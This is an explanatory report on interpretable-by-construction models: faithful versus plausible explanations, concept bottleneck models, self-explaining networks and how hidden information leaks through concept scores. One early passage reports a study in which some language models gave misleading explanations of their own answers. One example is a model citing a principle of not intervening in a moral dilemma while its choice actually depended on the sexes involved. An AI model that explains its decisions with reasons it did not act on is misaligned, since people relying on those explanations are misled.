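# Concept bottlenecks, self-explaining networks and model-written programs: explanations faithful by construction and the information that leaks through them

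## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful by construction?

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which compute answers through long chains of arithmetic using millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts automatically. A network can name the bird in a photograph or forecast whether a borrower will default, but nobody can read its reasons off the weights. Interpretability, or explainability, research tries to recover those reasons. Some methods explain a finished network's answers afterwards. Other researchers build the system so that every answer has to pass through an *intermediate* that a person can inspect, such as a list of named properties, a few words picked out of a document, or a short program. An explanation is *faithful by construction* when the system computes its answer from the same intermediate that it shows as its explanation.

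### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that earlier work on language processing had often conflated. A faithful explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, while a plausible one convinces people. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, illustrate the difference with two extremes. A printout of all the model's weights is perfectly faithful, but no reader could understand it. If users were instead asked how they would have decided the case and then shown their own reasons as the model's, they would find the explanation entirely plausible, even though it had nothing to do with the model.

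The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes is the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it leads the judge to trust the model without good reason. The judge cannot tell whether the explanation is faithful by reading it carefully, since that would require understanding the model well enough not to need an explanation.

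Explanations written after the fact are especially prone to this problem. In a common setup, one network produces the answer and a second network, trained on human-written explanations, writes an explanation for it. Training rewards the second network for sounding like a person, and nothing requires its text to reflect the first network's computation.

Today's language models explain their own answers, and these explanations are more faithful than this argument might suggest. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differ in one or two details. Other models predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, with and without seeing its explanation of the first. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading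 that all five predicting models got the second case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

It is also unclear how much tests of this type can show. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests which compare a model's outputs with each other measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A faithful explainer would have to pass them, but a model could also pass if it produced its answers by one internal process and its explanations by a quite different one. Mayne and colleagues' measure also compares only outputs, so it shows that explanations help to predict a model's behaviour, but not whether they describe the mechanism behind it.

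### The two-stage design

Faithfulness by construction tries to avoid the measurement problem through the layout of the system. Call the input x. A first stage turns x into an intermediate z, and a second stage f computes the answer from z alone:

y = f(z)

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, built a text classifier this way, called FRESH. They first train an ordinary model on whole documents and use it to score each word for importance. An extractor then keeps the highest-scoring words, say a fifth of the text, and a separate classifier is trained on only those words. Even if the importance scores are quite wrong about what influenced the first model, the claim of faithfulness still holds, because it concerns the final classifier, which receives only the extracted words.

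This report covers three families of systems that share the two-stage form. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts, which are human-named properties such as "black wings", and then predicts the label from those predictions. A self-explaining neural network computes concept values and weights from the input, outputs the sum of each value times its weight, and shows the values and weights as the explanation. In program-aided reasoning, a language model writes a program for a problem, and an interpreter or solver runs it to get the answer.

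In each case the layout guarantees the same thing: given z, the answer does not depend on x. In the notation of probability,

p(y | x, z) = p(y | z)

so someone who already has z gains nothing towards predicting the answer by looking at the input as well. With a fixed rule f, two inputs that share an intermediate get the same answer, however different they are in other respects. A person can also edit z, run f again, and see exactly what the system would answer for the edited version.

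Many systems look like this but lack the guarantee. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) studies language models that write a checklist, a rubric or a query and then make a decision with access to the original input. The decision has the form y = f(x, z), so a model can write a sound checklist and ignore it. The study tests for this by replacing the checklist with one that implies a different correct decision, keeping the input the same, and checking whether the decision changes accordingly. When y = f(z), the input can affect the decision only through z, so the test has no bypass to detect.

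### What the design leaves open

The guarantee covers the step from z to y. It does not ensure that z's labels are accurate or show how the system obtained z.

Naming part of a system after a function does not ensure that the part performs that function. A neural module network, for example, answers a question about a picture by assembling small trained modules into a readable program, such as compare(count(donuts), count(bagels)). But engineers usually train the modules only on whether the final answer is right, so the module named "count" may not actually count. Lyu and colleagues point out that "compare" could in principle produce the answer without using the counts, and experiments have confirmed failures of this sort. For concept bottlenecks, *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a faithful explanation: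 the model must detect its concepts accurately, and each concept's value must encode only the intended meaning. Researchers use the term *leakage* when an intermediate value contains information beyond its stated meaning and the next stage can use that information.

The way z is produced can make it misleading even when every label is accurate. A second paper by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describes an invented review that calls a film an interesting history of Iran and is disappointed only that it is so short. Suppose that "Iran" is even more strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data than "disappointed" is. A first stage trained to imitate the words people would highlight may classify the review as negative because of "Iran", then pass on "disappointed", which readers would find a more plausible reason.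 The second stage sees only "disappointed" and answers "negative". Given z, the answer does not depend on the rest of the review. Yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the answer, and a user who reads the highlighted word cannot tell. The example is a thought experiment, but the two-stage design does not rule it out.

The same gap exists for programs. Lyu and colleagues accept that a program faithfully explains how executing it produces the answer, but add that how the language model arrived at the program remains opaque. They advise being "extra cautious" about claims of faithfulness by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg had already insisted that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be tested like any other, and proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. On that view, a two-stage system has a strong guarantee of faithfulness only for its second stage,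 because the first is still an ordinary opaque model.

### When the intermediate is the answer under another name

An explanation can meet this guarantee and still be worthless. Suppose an opaque classifier sorts photographs into crows and gulls, but prints "black wings: yes" instead of "crow" and "black wings: no" instead of "gull". If z is this output and f translates it back into "crow" or "gull", then y = f(z) holds exactly. But the classifier has already made the decision by the time it prints z, so the explanation doesn't show how the decision was made. The explanation can also be false, because a white crow that the classifier recognises will be described as having black wings.

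Ordinary training can lead a model to encode its answer in the choice of which input features it reveals. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined methods that train two networks together: a selector, which picks the parts of the input to reveal, and a predictor, which sees only those parts. When L2X, one such method, could reveal only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, the predictor still identified 96% of the digits correctly. One pixel, light or dark, cannot distinguish ten digits, so the selector had classified the digit itself and signalled the result through its choice of pixel, and the predictor had learned the code. The paper also proves that the training objective favours this behaviour when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalizes each feature shown. Under these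 conditions, the optimal solution reveals at most one feature per input.

Text classifiers show signs of the same thing. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to guess a classifier's decisions from the positions of the highlighted words, without the words themselves. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, it guessed correctly 69% of the time for an older design that trains the selector and predictor together, and 54% for FRESH, which trains them separately. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this does not prove the predictor uses the positions. Positions will also be informative if a selector highlights one word and uses it to choose another, but in that case the reader can see the word that determined the choice.

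The test is whether the choice of what to show adds information beyond the values shown. In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) define a selector as free of label leakage if learning that it chose to reveal these values and hide the rest does not change the probability of any label given the revealed values. Feature leakage occurs when the choice provides information about the hidden values. They prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values that selection reveals.

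Their small example can be restated with two fair coin tosses, where heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. The predictor has to predict the total, and the selector selects which coins to uncover.

| Coin 1 | Coin 2 | What the selector uncovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | coin 1, showing 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | coin 2, showing 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | coin 2, showing 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | neither coin | 0 |

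The predictor always gets the total number of heads right, even though the total depends on both coins and this selector never uncovers more than one. A reader who sees only that coin 1 shows heads would think totals of 1 and 2 equally likely. The predictor answers 2 with certainty, because the selector uncovers coin 1 only when both coins show heads.

### How much information can pass, and about what

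Information theory puts numbers on this. The *entropy* of an uncertain quantity X is the average uncertainty about it, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over the possible values. One fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and two have 2 bits. The total number of heads has 1.5 bits, somewhat less, because a total of 1 comes up half the time. *Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

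I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

Here H(X | Z) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after one learns Z. If somebody always uncovers coin 1, 1 bit of uncertainty about the total remains, so coin 1 carries 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits about it. The selector in the table produces four different displays, so each identifies both coins, and z carries all 2 bits about x and all 1.5 bits about the total. A reader who went only by the uncovered faces would still have an average of 1.125 bits of uncertainty about the total.

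A theorem called the *data processing inequality* applies to every design of the form y = f(z). Processing a signal cannot add information about its source, and therefore

I(x; y) ≤ I(x; z)

The answer contains no more information about the input than the intermediate does. An intermediate made of five yes-or-no entries can take 32 different values, so it can pass on at most 5 bits, whatever the networks on either side of it do. But answers often contain so little information that even a very narrow intermediate may encode the whole answer. Naming one of ten equally common digits takes only about 3.3 bits, while an intermediate that only selects one of the 784 pixels in a standard digit image can convey up to 9.6 bits.

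The inequality also limits only how much information passes through the intermediate, not what the information is about. Suppose the intermediate for the two coins is a note with a single yes or no on it. The note could record whether coin 1 shows heads, whether coin 2 does, or whether the two coins match. In each case it carries exactly 1 bit about the pair. If the note recorded whether the coins match but was labeled "coin 1 shows heads", every term in the inequality would keep its value.

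## How does a concept bottleneck model work?

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the intermediate is a list of scores, one for each concept the designers chose beforehand. Researchers were already building face and animal recognisers this way in 2009, but networks that went straight from the image to the answer soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the approach in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) by showing that a modern network can route its answers through a layer of concepts with little or no loss of accuracy.

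### Two parts and three ways to train them

The first part of a CBM, the concept encoder g, takes an input x, such as an X-ray, and outputs a score for each of k concepts. The second part, the label predictor f, takes those scores and outputs the label:

ŷ = f(g(x))

To build one, engineers take an ordinary image network, resize one of its layers to k units, and train each unit to match one concept. This requires training examples that people have annotated with the true concepts c and label y. After training, the model needs only the input x.

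Training adjusts a network to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Let L_C(g(x), c) be the error in the predicted concepts, summed over all k concepts, and let L_Y be the error in the predicted label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using these losses. The sums in the formulas below run over the training examples.

*Independent* training fits the two parts separately, each to human annotations:

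g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c)

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y)

This trains the encoder only to match the annotators, and the label predictor f only to predict the label from the true concepts. In use, though, f receives the encoder's predictions, including kinds of mistakes that were absent from its training data.

*Sequential* training produces the encoder in the same way, then trains the label predictor on the encoder's output:

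f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

The label predictor can now adapt to the encoder, for instance by giving less weight to a concept that the encoder often gets wrong. The encoder is fixed at this stage, so the label error does not affect it.

*Joint* training fits both parts at once:

f and g minimise Σ [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) ]

In joint training, the label error also adjusts the encoder. Training therefore favours moving a concept score away from its annotation whenever this reduces the label error by more than λ times the added concept error. When λ = 0, the result is an ordinary network whose units may still have concept names, although nothing makes their values match those concepts. As λ grows towards infinity, the concept term dominates and joint training approaches sequential training.

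The concept loss trains each unit to encode its concept but does not penalize it for encoding other information too. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that, in the worst case, a unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective, as long as the concept can be recovered from it.

### Knees and birds

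Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks that later papers have used repeatedly. One is to grade the severity of knee arthritis from an X-ray on a scale from 0 to 3. The data cover 4,172 patients and 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. The ten concepts describe bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowing of the joint space in different parts of the knee. Radiologists use the same features to assign the grade, so the concepts suit the task unusually well.

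The other task is to name the species of a bird in a photograph. The dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers had annotated each photograph with 312 yes-or-no attributes, but they disagreed with one another, some calling a belly red and others reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows had black wings, they recorded black wings for all crows. They then kept only the 112 attributes that occurred in at least ten species. Because of the vote, every photograph of a species has the same annotations, even if the bird is a juvenile or its wings are hidden.

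The table gives the errors on test images. X-ray errors are root mean square errors, measured in grades for the label and in standard deviations for the concepts.

| Model | X-ray grade error | Wrong bird species | X-ray concept error | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
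| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

On X-rays, the bottleneck models did at least as well as a standard network. On birds they did worse, though joint training closed most of the gap. The standard network has no concept layer, so its concept errors are those of a *linear probe*, a simple formula fitted afterwards to read each concept off the network's internal values. The bird percentages make the probe look better than it is, because a typical bird has about one attribute in ten, and a model that always answered "no" would be wrong only about 10% of the time. On the F1 score, which gives no credit for correct "no" answers, the bottleneck models reached 0.92 and the probe 0.77.

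The bottleneck had other advantages. With a quarter of the X-ray data, the sequential model matched a standard network trained on all of it. Koh and colleagues also pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network got 63% of the species wrong and the joint model 48%. In the training images, the background was an excellent clue to the species but a poor clue to any one attribute, because species with different backgrounds share the same attributes.

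### Correcting a concept by hand

The main attraction of the design is that a user can intervene by changing the concept scores. Suppose a radiologist reads the scores for a knee and sees that the encoder has missed a bone spur. She can correct that score, leave the other nine alone, and run f again to get a new grade. She can also enter false values on purpose, to test whether the model would still predict severe arthritis without the narrowed joint. These interventions give information about the model, not the disease. Swelling might help to predict arthritis without causing it, and correcting the swelling score could still improve the prediction.

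This is simple if the label predictor takes concept values directly. In the sequential and joint bird models, however, it takes *logits*. A logit ℓ is a score that can be any real number and corresponds to the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ))

A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%. A probability of 100% would require an infinite logit, as Almudévar and colleagues note, so no finite logit means "this bird certainly has black wings". Koh and colleagues instead take the logits that the encoder gave for that attribute across the training images. They enter the 95th percentile if the attribute is present and the 5th if it is absent.

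As an example with invented numbers, suppose the encoder gives "black wings" a logit of −1 (a probability of 27%) for a bird whose wings are plainly black. The person replaces it with 4 (98%), the 95th percentile for this attribute. In the bird models f is a weighted sum, so if "black wings" has a weight of 0.5 in the score for "crow", that score rises by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and "crow" may become the highest-scoring species.

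The percentile rule fits rare attributes less well. The rarest attributes that Koh and colleagues kept occur in ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of the photographs. The 95th percentile for these attributes falls near the boundary between birds that have the attribute and birds that lack it, even with a perfect encoder, so entering that value may not express a clear "yes".

The corrections in the experiments came from the datasets' own annotations, not from an expert. On X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Of the three training methods, independent training gave slightly the worst results with no corrections and the best with all ten, which makes sense because its label predictor had learned from true concepts. A joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when it received true concept values, because its scores had drifted too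 far from the annotations. Replacing the three-layer label predictor with a weighted sum left accuracy before correction similar but made interventions less effective, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

On birds, they corrected related attributes together, so one answer about wing colour set all the wing-colour entries. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several answers, and again the independent model benefited most. A joint model that passed probabilities to f instead of logits improved more with corrections, but had a higher error without them (22.4% against 19.9%). The bird results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment was run as if people never misidentify an attribute, and each correction supplies part of the species' standard description even if the individual bird differs from it.

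The bird experiment also wasted some questions by asking them in random order. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) chooses the next question separately for each image. Its method scores concepts higher when the encoder is unsure about them and when they would change the predicted label more, then subtracts a penalty for asking. With five questions, it gained 5% to 10% in accuracy over competing methods on birds, knee X-rays and chest X-rays.

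### Concepts as vectors

A concept bottleneck model works best when its concepts contain everything that matters for the label, but often they don't. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) built a test from photographs of celebrities with 256 possible labels and only six yes-or-no concepts. Six yes-or-no concepts have 64 combinations, so a model that passes on only *hard* concepts, which are rounded to yes or no, can predict at most 64 of the 256 labels. *Soft* concepts, which are unrounded numbers such as probabilities, don't have this limit.

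A concept embedding model (CEM) makes more room. For each concept i, the encoder computes two vectors from the input, c⁺ for the case where the concept is present and c⁻ for the case where it is absent. It also estimates from both vectors the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on a mixture:

cᵢ = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

If p is 0.1, the label predictor receives 0.1 c⁺ + 0.9 c⁻. When a person corrects p to 1, the predictor receives c⁺ alone. To make the label predictor respond to such corrections, the training procedure randomly replaces each p with its true value, a quarter of the time in the main experiments.

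CEMs matched or beat ordinary networks in accuracy, and beat CBMs with single-number concepts by up to 45 percentage points on a synthetic task with an incomplete concept set. They also gained more from corrections than models that add unlabelled units beside the concepts. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues deliberately entered wrong concept values, a CEM could tolerate a few errors without losing much accuracy. They suggest this is because even the vector for the wrong state contains information about the label.

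That robustness weakens the explanation, because the reader of a CEM sees the probabilities while f computes the label from the vectors. In one bird experiment with 28 concepts, each vector had 16 numbers, so the reader saw 28 numbers and f received 448. Two photographs with identical probabilities can therefore get different labels, which cannot happen when f receives only the displayed scores. Even if a person sets every probability to its true value, the vectors depend on the photograph. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, conclude that CEMs are still subject to the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and favor accuracy.

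### Concepts named by language models

The other practical obstacle is annotation, because somebody has to choose the concepts and mark them on thousands of examples. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) automated both jobs in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. They asked the language model GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it, and its broader categories. They then deleted long phrases, near-duplicates, and anything too close to a class name, because such a concept would only restate the answer.

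Instead of annotators, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image. They trained each concept unit so that its values across the training images rose and fell with CLIP's scores for the concept's name, and discarded units that matched those scores poorly. The label predictor scores each class with a weighted sum of only about 25 to 35 concepts. On ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, the model had 4,505 concepts and reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% for the original network. On CUB it reached 74%, compared with 77%, without using any of the human attributes.

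This made CBMs possible for data that nobody had annotated. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses GPT-4o to propose concepts for chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung, and a CLIP-like medical model to score those concepts. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) spreads concepts from a language model over a decision tree.

Each branching point uses its own small set of concepts to choose the next branch. The probability of a class is essentially the product of the probabilities along its path. A reader can follow the decision one step at a time, and concepts from other branches have little influence on the decision.

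When labelling is automated, a concept means whatever the scoring model responds to. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) argues that dropping human labels makes concept predictions less reliable, and that no good general model exists to replace them for proteins. The concepts a language model suggests can also be poor. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that, on four image networks, general ready-made concept lists gave accuracies two to three percentage points higher than generated lists. It attributes the difference to spurious correlations and invented associations in the generated lists.

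### Concept layers in language models

Researchers have since put concept layers into language models. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) begins with text classifiers. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, a smaller model scores how closely each training text matches each concept, and the classifier learns to reproduce the scores. The classifier correctly labelled 98.1% of Yelp business reviews as positive or negative, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary classifier.

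Before training, Sun and colleagues set a text's score for a concept to zero if ChatGPT had listed that concept under a class other than the text's true label. For example, a negative review that praises the food gets zero for "amazing flavors". This raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average, but it also puts label information into the concept targets, so part of the gain may come from concept units that partly predict the label.

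The units seem to keep much of their stated meaning. When Sun and colleagues switched off the concept "overpriced", the model's prediction changed from negative to positive for 2,726 test reviews. A separate language model classified 79% of those reviews as mentioning that something was overpriced.

Writing text is harder than classifying it, because no list of concepts covers everything needed to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore gave their text generator, based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, unlabelled units alongside the concept units. The unlabelled units let information bypass the concepts, which weakened control over the output. When the researchers turned up the unit for one of four news topics, only 52% of the generated texts were on that topic. The figure rose to 85% after they trained the unlabelled units so that a simple classifier could not recover the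 topic from them.

The largest recent example is Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained from scratch with over 33,000 machine-named concepts. Just before it chooses a word, the model splits its internal state h, a long vector, into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

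The known part is a weighted sum of vectors for named concepts, and the unknown part is a weighted sum of vectors without names. The score of every possible next word is then an exact sum of contributions from the three parts. During training, Madsen and colleagues often substitute annotated concepts for predicted ones, a variation on independent training meant to limit leakage. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

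The machine's names fit their concepts fairly well. Human raters who saw the words associated with a concept gave the machine's name an average of 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. But when people first tried to name such word lists themselves, they found a recognisable concept in only 55% of cases.

The exact sum guarantees less than it may seem to, because the residual is defined as whatever the two concept parts leave over. In normal use, the three parts therefore always add up to h, and the layer removes no information. Madsen and colleagues randomly drop the residual during training to discourage reliance on it. They report that the concepts' share of the word scores rises as models grow, but that share includes the unknown concepts, which outnumber the named ones and which a reader cannot interpret by name.

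## How does hidden information get through a concept bottleneck?

Suppose a bird model scores the concept "black wings" with one of four values: 0.03, 0.10, 0.90 or 0.97. Rounding the score to 0 or 1 always gives the right answer about the wings. But the encoder outputs the higher value of each pair (0.10 or 0.97) if the bird migrates and the lower one (0.03 or 0.90) if it doesn't.

| Black wings? | Migrates? | Score for "black wings" |
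|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.03 |
| no | yes | 0.10 |
| yes | no | 0.90 |
| yes | yes | 0.97 |

In this invented example, half of the birds have black wings, half migrate, and the two traits are independent. The true concept therefore carries 0 bits about migration. The score carries 1 bit about the wings and another bit about migration, and a small neural network could easily learn to answer "migrates" for 0.10 and 0.97. A person who saw 0.90 for one bird and 0.97 for another would probably conclude only that the model was fairly sure both had black wings.

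C is the true concept, Ĉ is the score and Y is the label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls it task leakage when the score carries more information about the label than the true concept does, I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), as is the case here. It calls it interconcept leakage when a score carries extra information about other concepts.

The code adds little to the concept loss, which is commonly −ln p, where p is the probability that the encoder gives to the correct answer. Here p is always 0.97 or 0.90, so the average loss is 0.068, compared with 0 for an encoder that is always right and completely certain. A label predictor that can only guess whether a bird migrates has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, and the code can remove nearly all of it. Joint training therefore favours the code whenever λ, the weight on the concept loss, is below about 10. Koh and colleagues'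 joint model for birds used λ = 0.01.

### Pressure from the label

Trained networks develop codes of this sort. Parisini and colleagues gave small models two yes-or-no concepts and a label that was "yes" if at least one concept was present. In a jointly trained model with λ = 1, the scores for the first concept already varied with the second concept and the label. With λ = 0.01, the spread of those scores looked more like the label's than the first concept's.

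Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found the same thing on real images in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They used the knee X-rays and ten concepts from Koh and colleagues, but trained a separate model for each concept, with a single unit as its concept layer. One concept alone, such as the narrowing of the joint in one place, should not be enough to grade arthritis well. They compared each model with a predictor that received the concept's true value. The errors below are in grades, and each range covers the ten concepts.

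| Model | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given the true concepts | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With one concept, the joint models graded knees almost as well as a standard network with no bottleneck, which had an error of 0.441 in Koh and colleagues' tests. The choice of concept made little difference. The lowest joint error, 0.44, came from a concept whose true value was among the least useful for grading, with an error of 0.80 when used alone. The true concepts are far more useful together than alone, but the joint model gained little from adding the other nine, presumably because its single unit already carried most of the information it could extract from the X-ray.

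Margeloiu and colleagues also examined which concepts each bird model relied on for each species, and compared the pattern with that of a predictor trained on true concepts. The R² between the two patterns, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. They acknowledge that results for joint models depend heavily on λ, and that a larger value would keep the concepts closer to their annotations.

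Label pressure can distort concepts even when the concept set is complete. Parisini and colleagues list a label predictor of the wrong form among the causes of leakage. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, and the label predictor can only add up the two scores and compare the sum with a threshold. With true values of 0 and 1 this is impossible, because the sum is 1 for the cases that should be "yes" and lies on either side of 1 for the others. But an encoder could report the following scores:

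| Concepts present | Score 1 | Score 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| first only | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| second only | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Every score still rounds to the right answer, and a threshold of 1.3 now gives the right label each time. The encoder has done part of the label prediction, where a reader would not look for it.

### Surplus precision

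Sequential training removes this pressure because engineers finish training the encoder before they use the label error. Even so, the sequential model tested by Margeloiu and colleagues had a slightly lower error than the predictor with the true concept for nine of the ten concepts, by as much as 0.09, and the same error for the tenth. They judged the two to perform much alike.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that an encoder can leak information about a task that played no part in its training. They used images of handwritten digits, with equal numbers of odd and even ones, and chose "is 4" and "is 5" as the concepts. Then they removed every 4 and every 5 from the data. The true value of both concepts was now "no" for every image, so the true values could predict odd or even no better than chance. They trained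 the encoder on the concepts alone, froze it, and trained a second network to predict odd or even from the encoder's two probabilities. The second network was right 69% of the time.

The explanation is geometric. In the simplest case, the last step of an encoder takes a list of numbers h that describes the image and computes a logit for the concept:

ℓ = w · h + b

The boundary between "no" and "yes" lies where ℓ = 0, and an image's distance from it is |ℓ| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. Since the probability can be converted back to ℓ, a soft concept encodes both which side of the boundary an image is on and how far away it is. For example, an encoder that can recognise fours will usually give an open-topped 9 a higher score than a 0, although both are clearly not fours. Two concepts with different boundaries provide two such distances, which the label predictor can use as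 coordinates to draw its own boundary.

Mahinpei and colleagues looked at the direction along which the digit images vary most. A classifier given only an image's position in this direction could tell odd from even 86% of the time. The "is 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with that position and the "is 5" score had one of −0.67, so both scores contained rough information about it.

This case is extreme because the encoder had no examples of a 4 or a 5 to learn from, and all the useful information lay in how close to zero its two scores were. A second test, on artificial data, is more like ordinary use. Each data point had two features and belonged to one of three concepts, and the border between the two labels cut across the concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. The encoder identified the right concept 87.0% of the time, yet a label predictor trained on its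 output reached 95.9% accuracy, close to the 99.3% reached by a network that received the features directly.

So a model with imperfect concepts predicted the label much better than perfect concepts could. The encoder had done little more than rotate the data so that each output lined up with a concept. When Mahinpei and colleagues squeezed the same outputs into the range from 0 to 1, accuracy dropped to 89.5%. A technical choice unrelated to the concepts' meaning therefore changed how useful they appeared. For the same reason, tremors themselves may not be a good predictor of Parkinson's disease, even if a model predicts the disease well from a soft score for "increased tremors".

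### Missing concepts

Leakage gets worse when the concept set is incomplete, because the model can then reach high accuracy only by passing extra information through the concept scores. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from tumour biopsies, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. If the biopsy images contain some hint of spread, training may encode it in the grade score. A doctor who then corrects the grade also removes or alters that hint, so the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

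Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent random numbers, x, y and z. The label was "yes" if at least two of them were positive. The model received seven features computed from the numbers. Its concept layer had two units, one for "x is positive" and one for "y is positive", and none for z.

A model that is given only the true values of these two concepts can reach at most 75% accuracy. When x and y are both positive the label must be "yes", and when both are negative it must be "no", but in the other half of the cases the label depends on z, so the model has to guess. Mahinpei and colleagues mainly report the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The model has to guess the order only when both cases are in the undecided half, which happens for one pair in four, so the best possible AUC is 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875. A network trained on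 the true concepts got exactly that, while the jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999.

The units for x and y also carried information about the missing concept, whether z was positive. They predicted it with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74, where 0.5 would mean no information, although z is independent of x and y. Each unit still predicted its own concept with an AUC of at least 0.97, so someone checking the units for accuracy would have found little wrong. Even in a model with units for all three concepts, each unit predicted the other concepts with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67.

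Two obvious repairs did not work. The first was to add a third, unlabeled unit meant to hold the missing concept. This unit predicted z with an average AUC of 0.4, but the results varied enormously between runs. An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because the ranking is reliably backwards, so the extra unit may well have carried z in many runs. But the named units still carried z too, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69.

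The other repair was *concept whitening*, which forces the units of a layer to be uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues tested it on the task of deciding whether a digit from 1 to 6 is less than 4, with one unit assigned to "is 1" and another to "is 2". The layer passed the purity checks that the method's inventors had proposed, but a separate network could still identify any of the concepts "is 1", "is 2" and "is 3" from any single unit with over 95% accuracy.

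This happens for two reasons. Each unit in a whitened layer produces a grid of numbers, and the purity checks use only one summary of that grid. The more fundamental reason is that uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other. If X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, the correlation between X and X² is zero, even though X determines X². The final layer of the whitened model was also misleading, because it gave "is 1" a weight of 0.874 and "is 2" a weight of 0.056, although the two matter equally for the answer.

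### Correlated concepts and evidence from the wrong place

A concept score can also be correct for the wrong reason. If birds with a certain wing pattern nearly always have a certain beak, an encoder can learn to predict the wing pattern from the beak.

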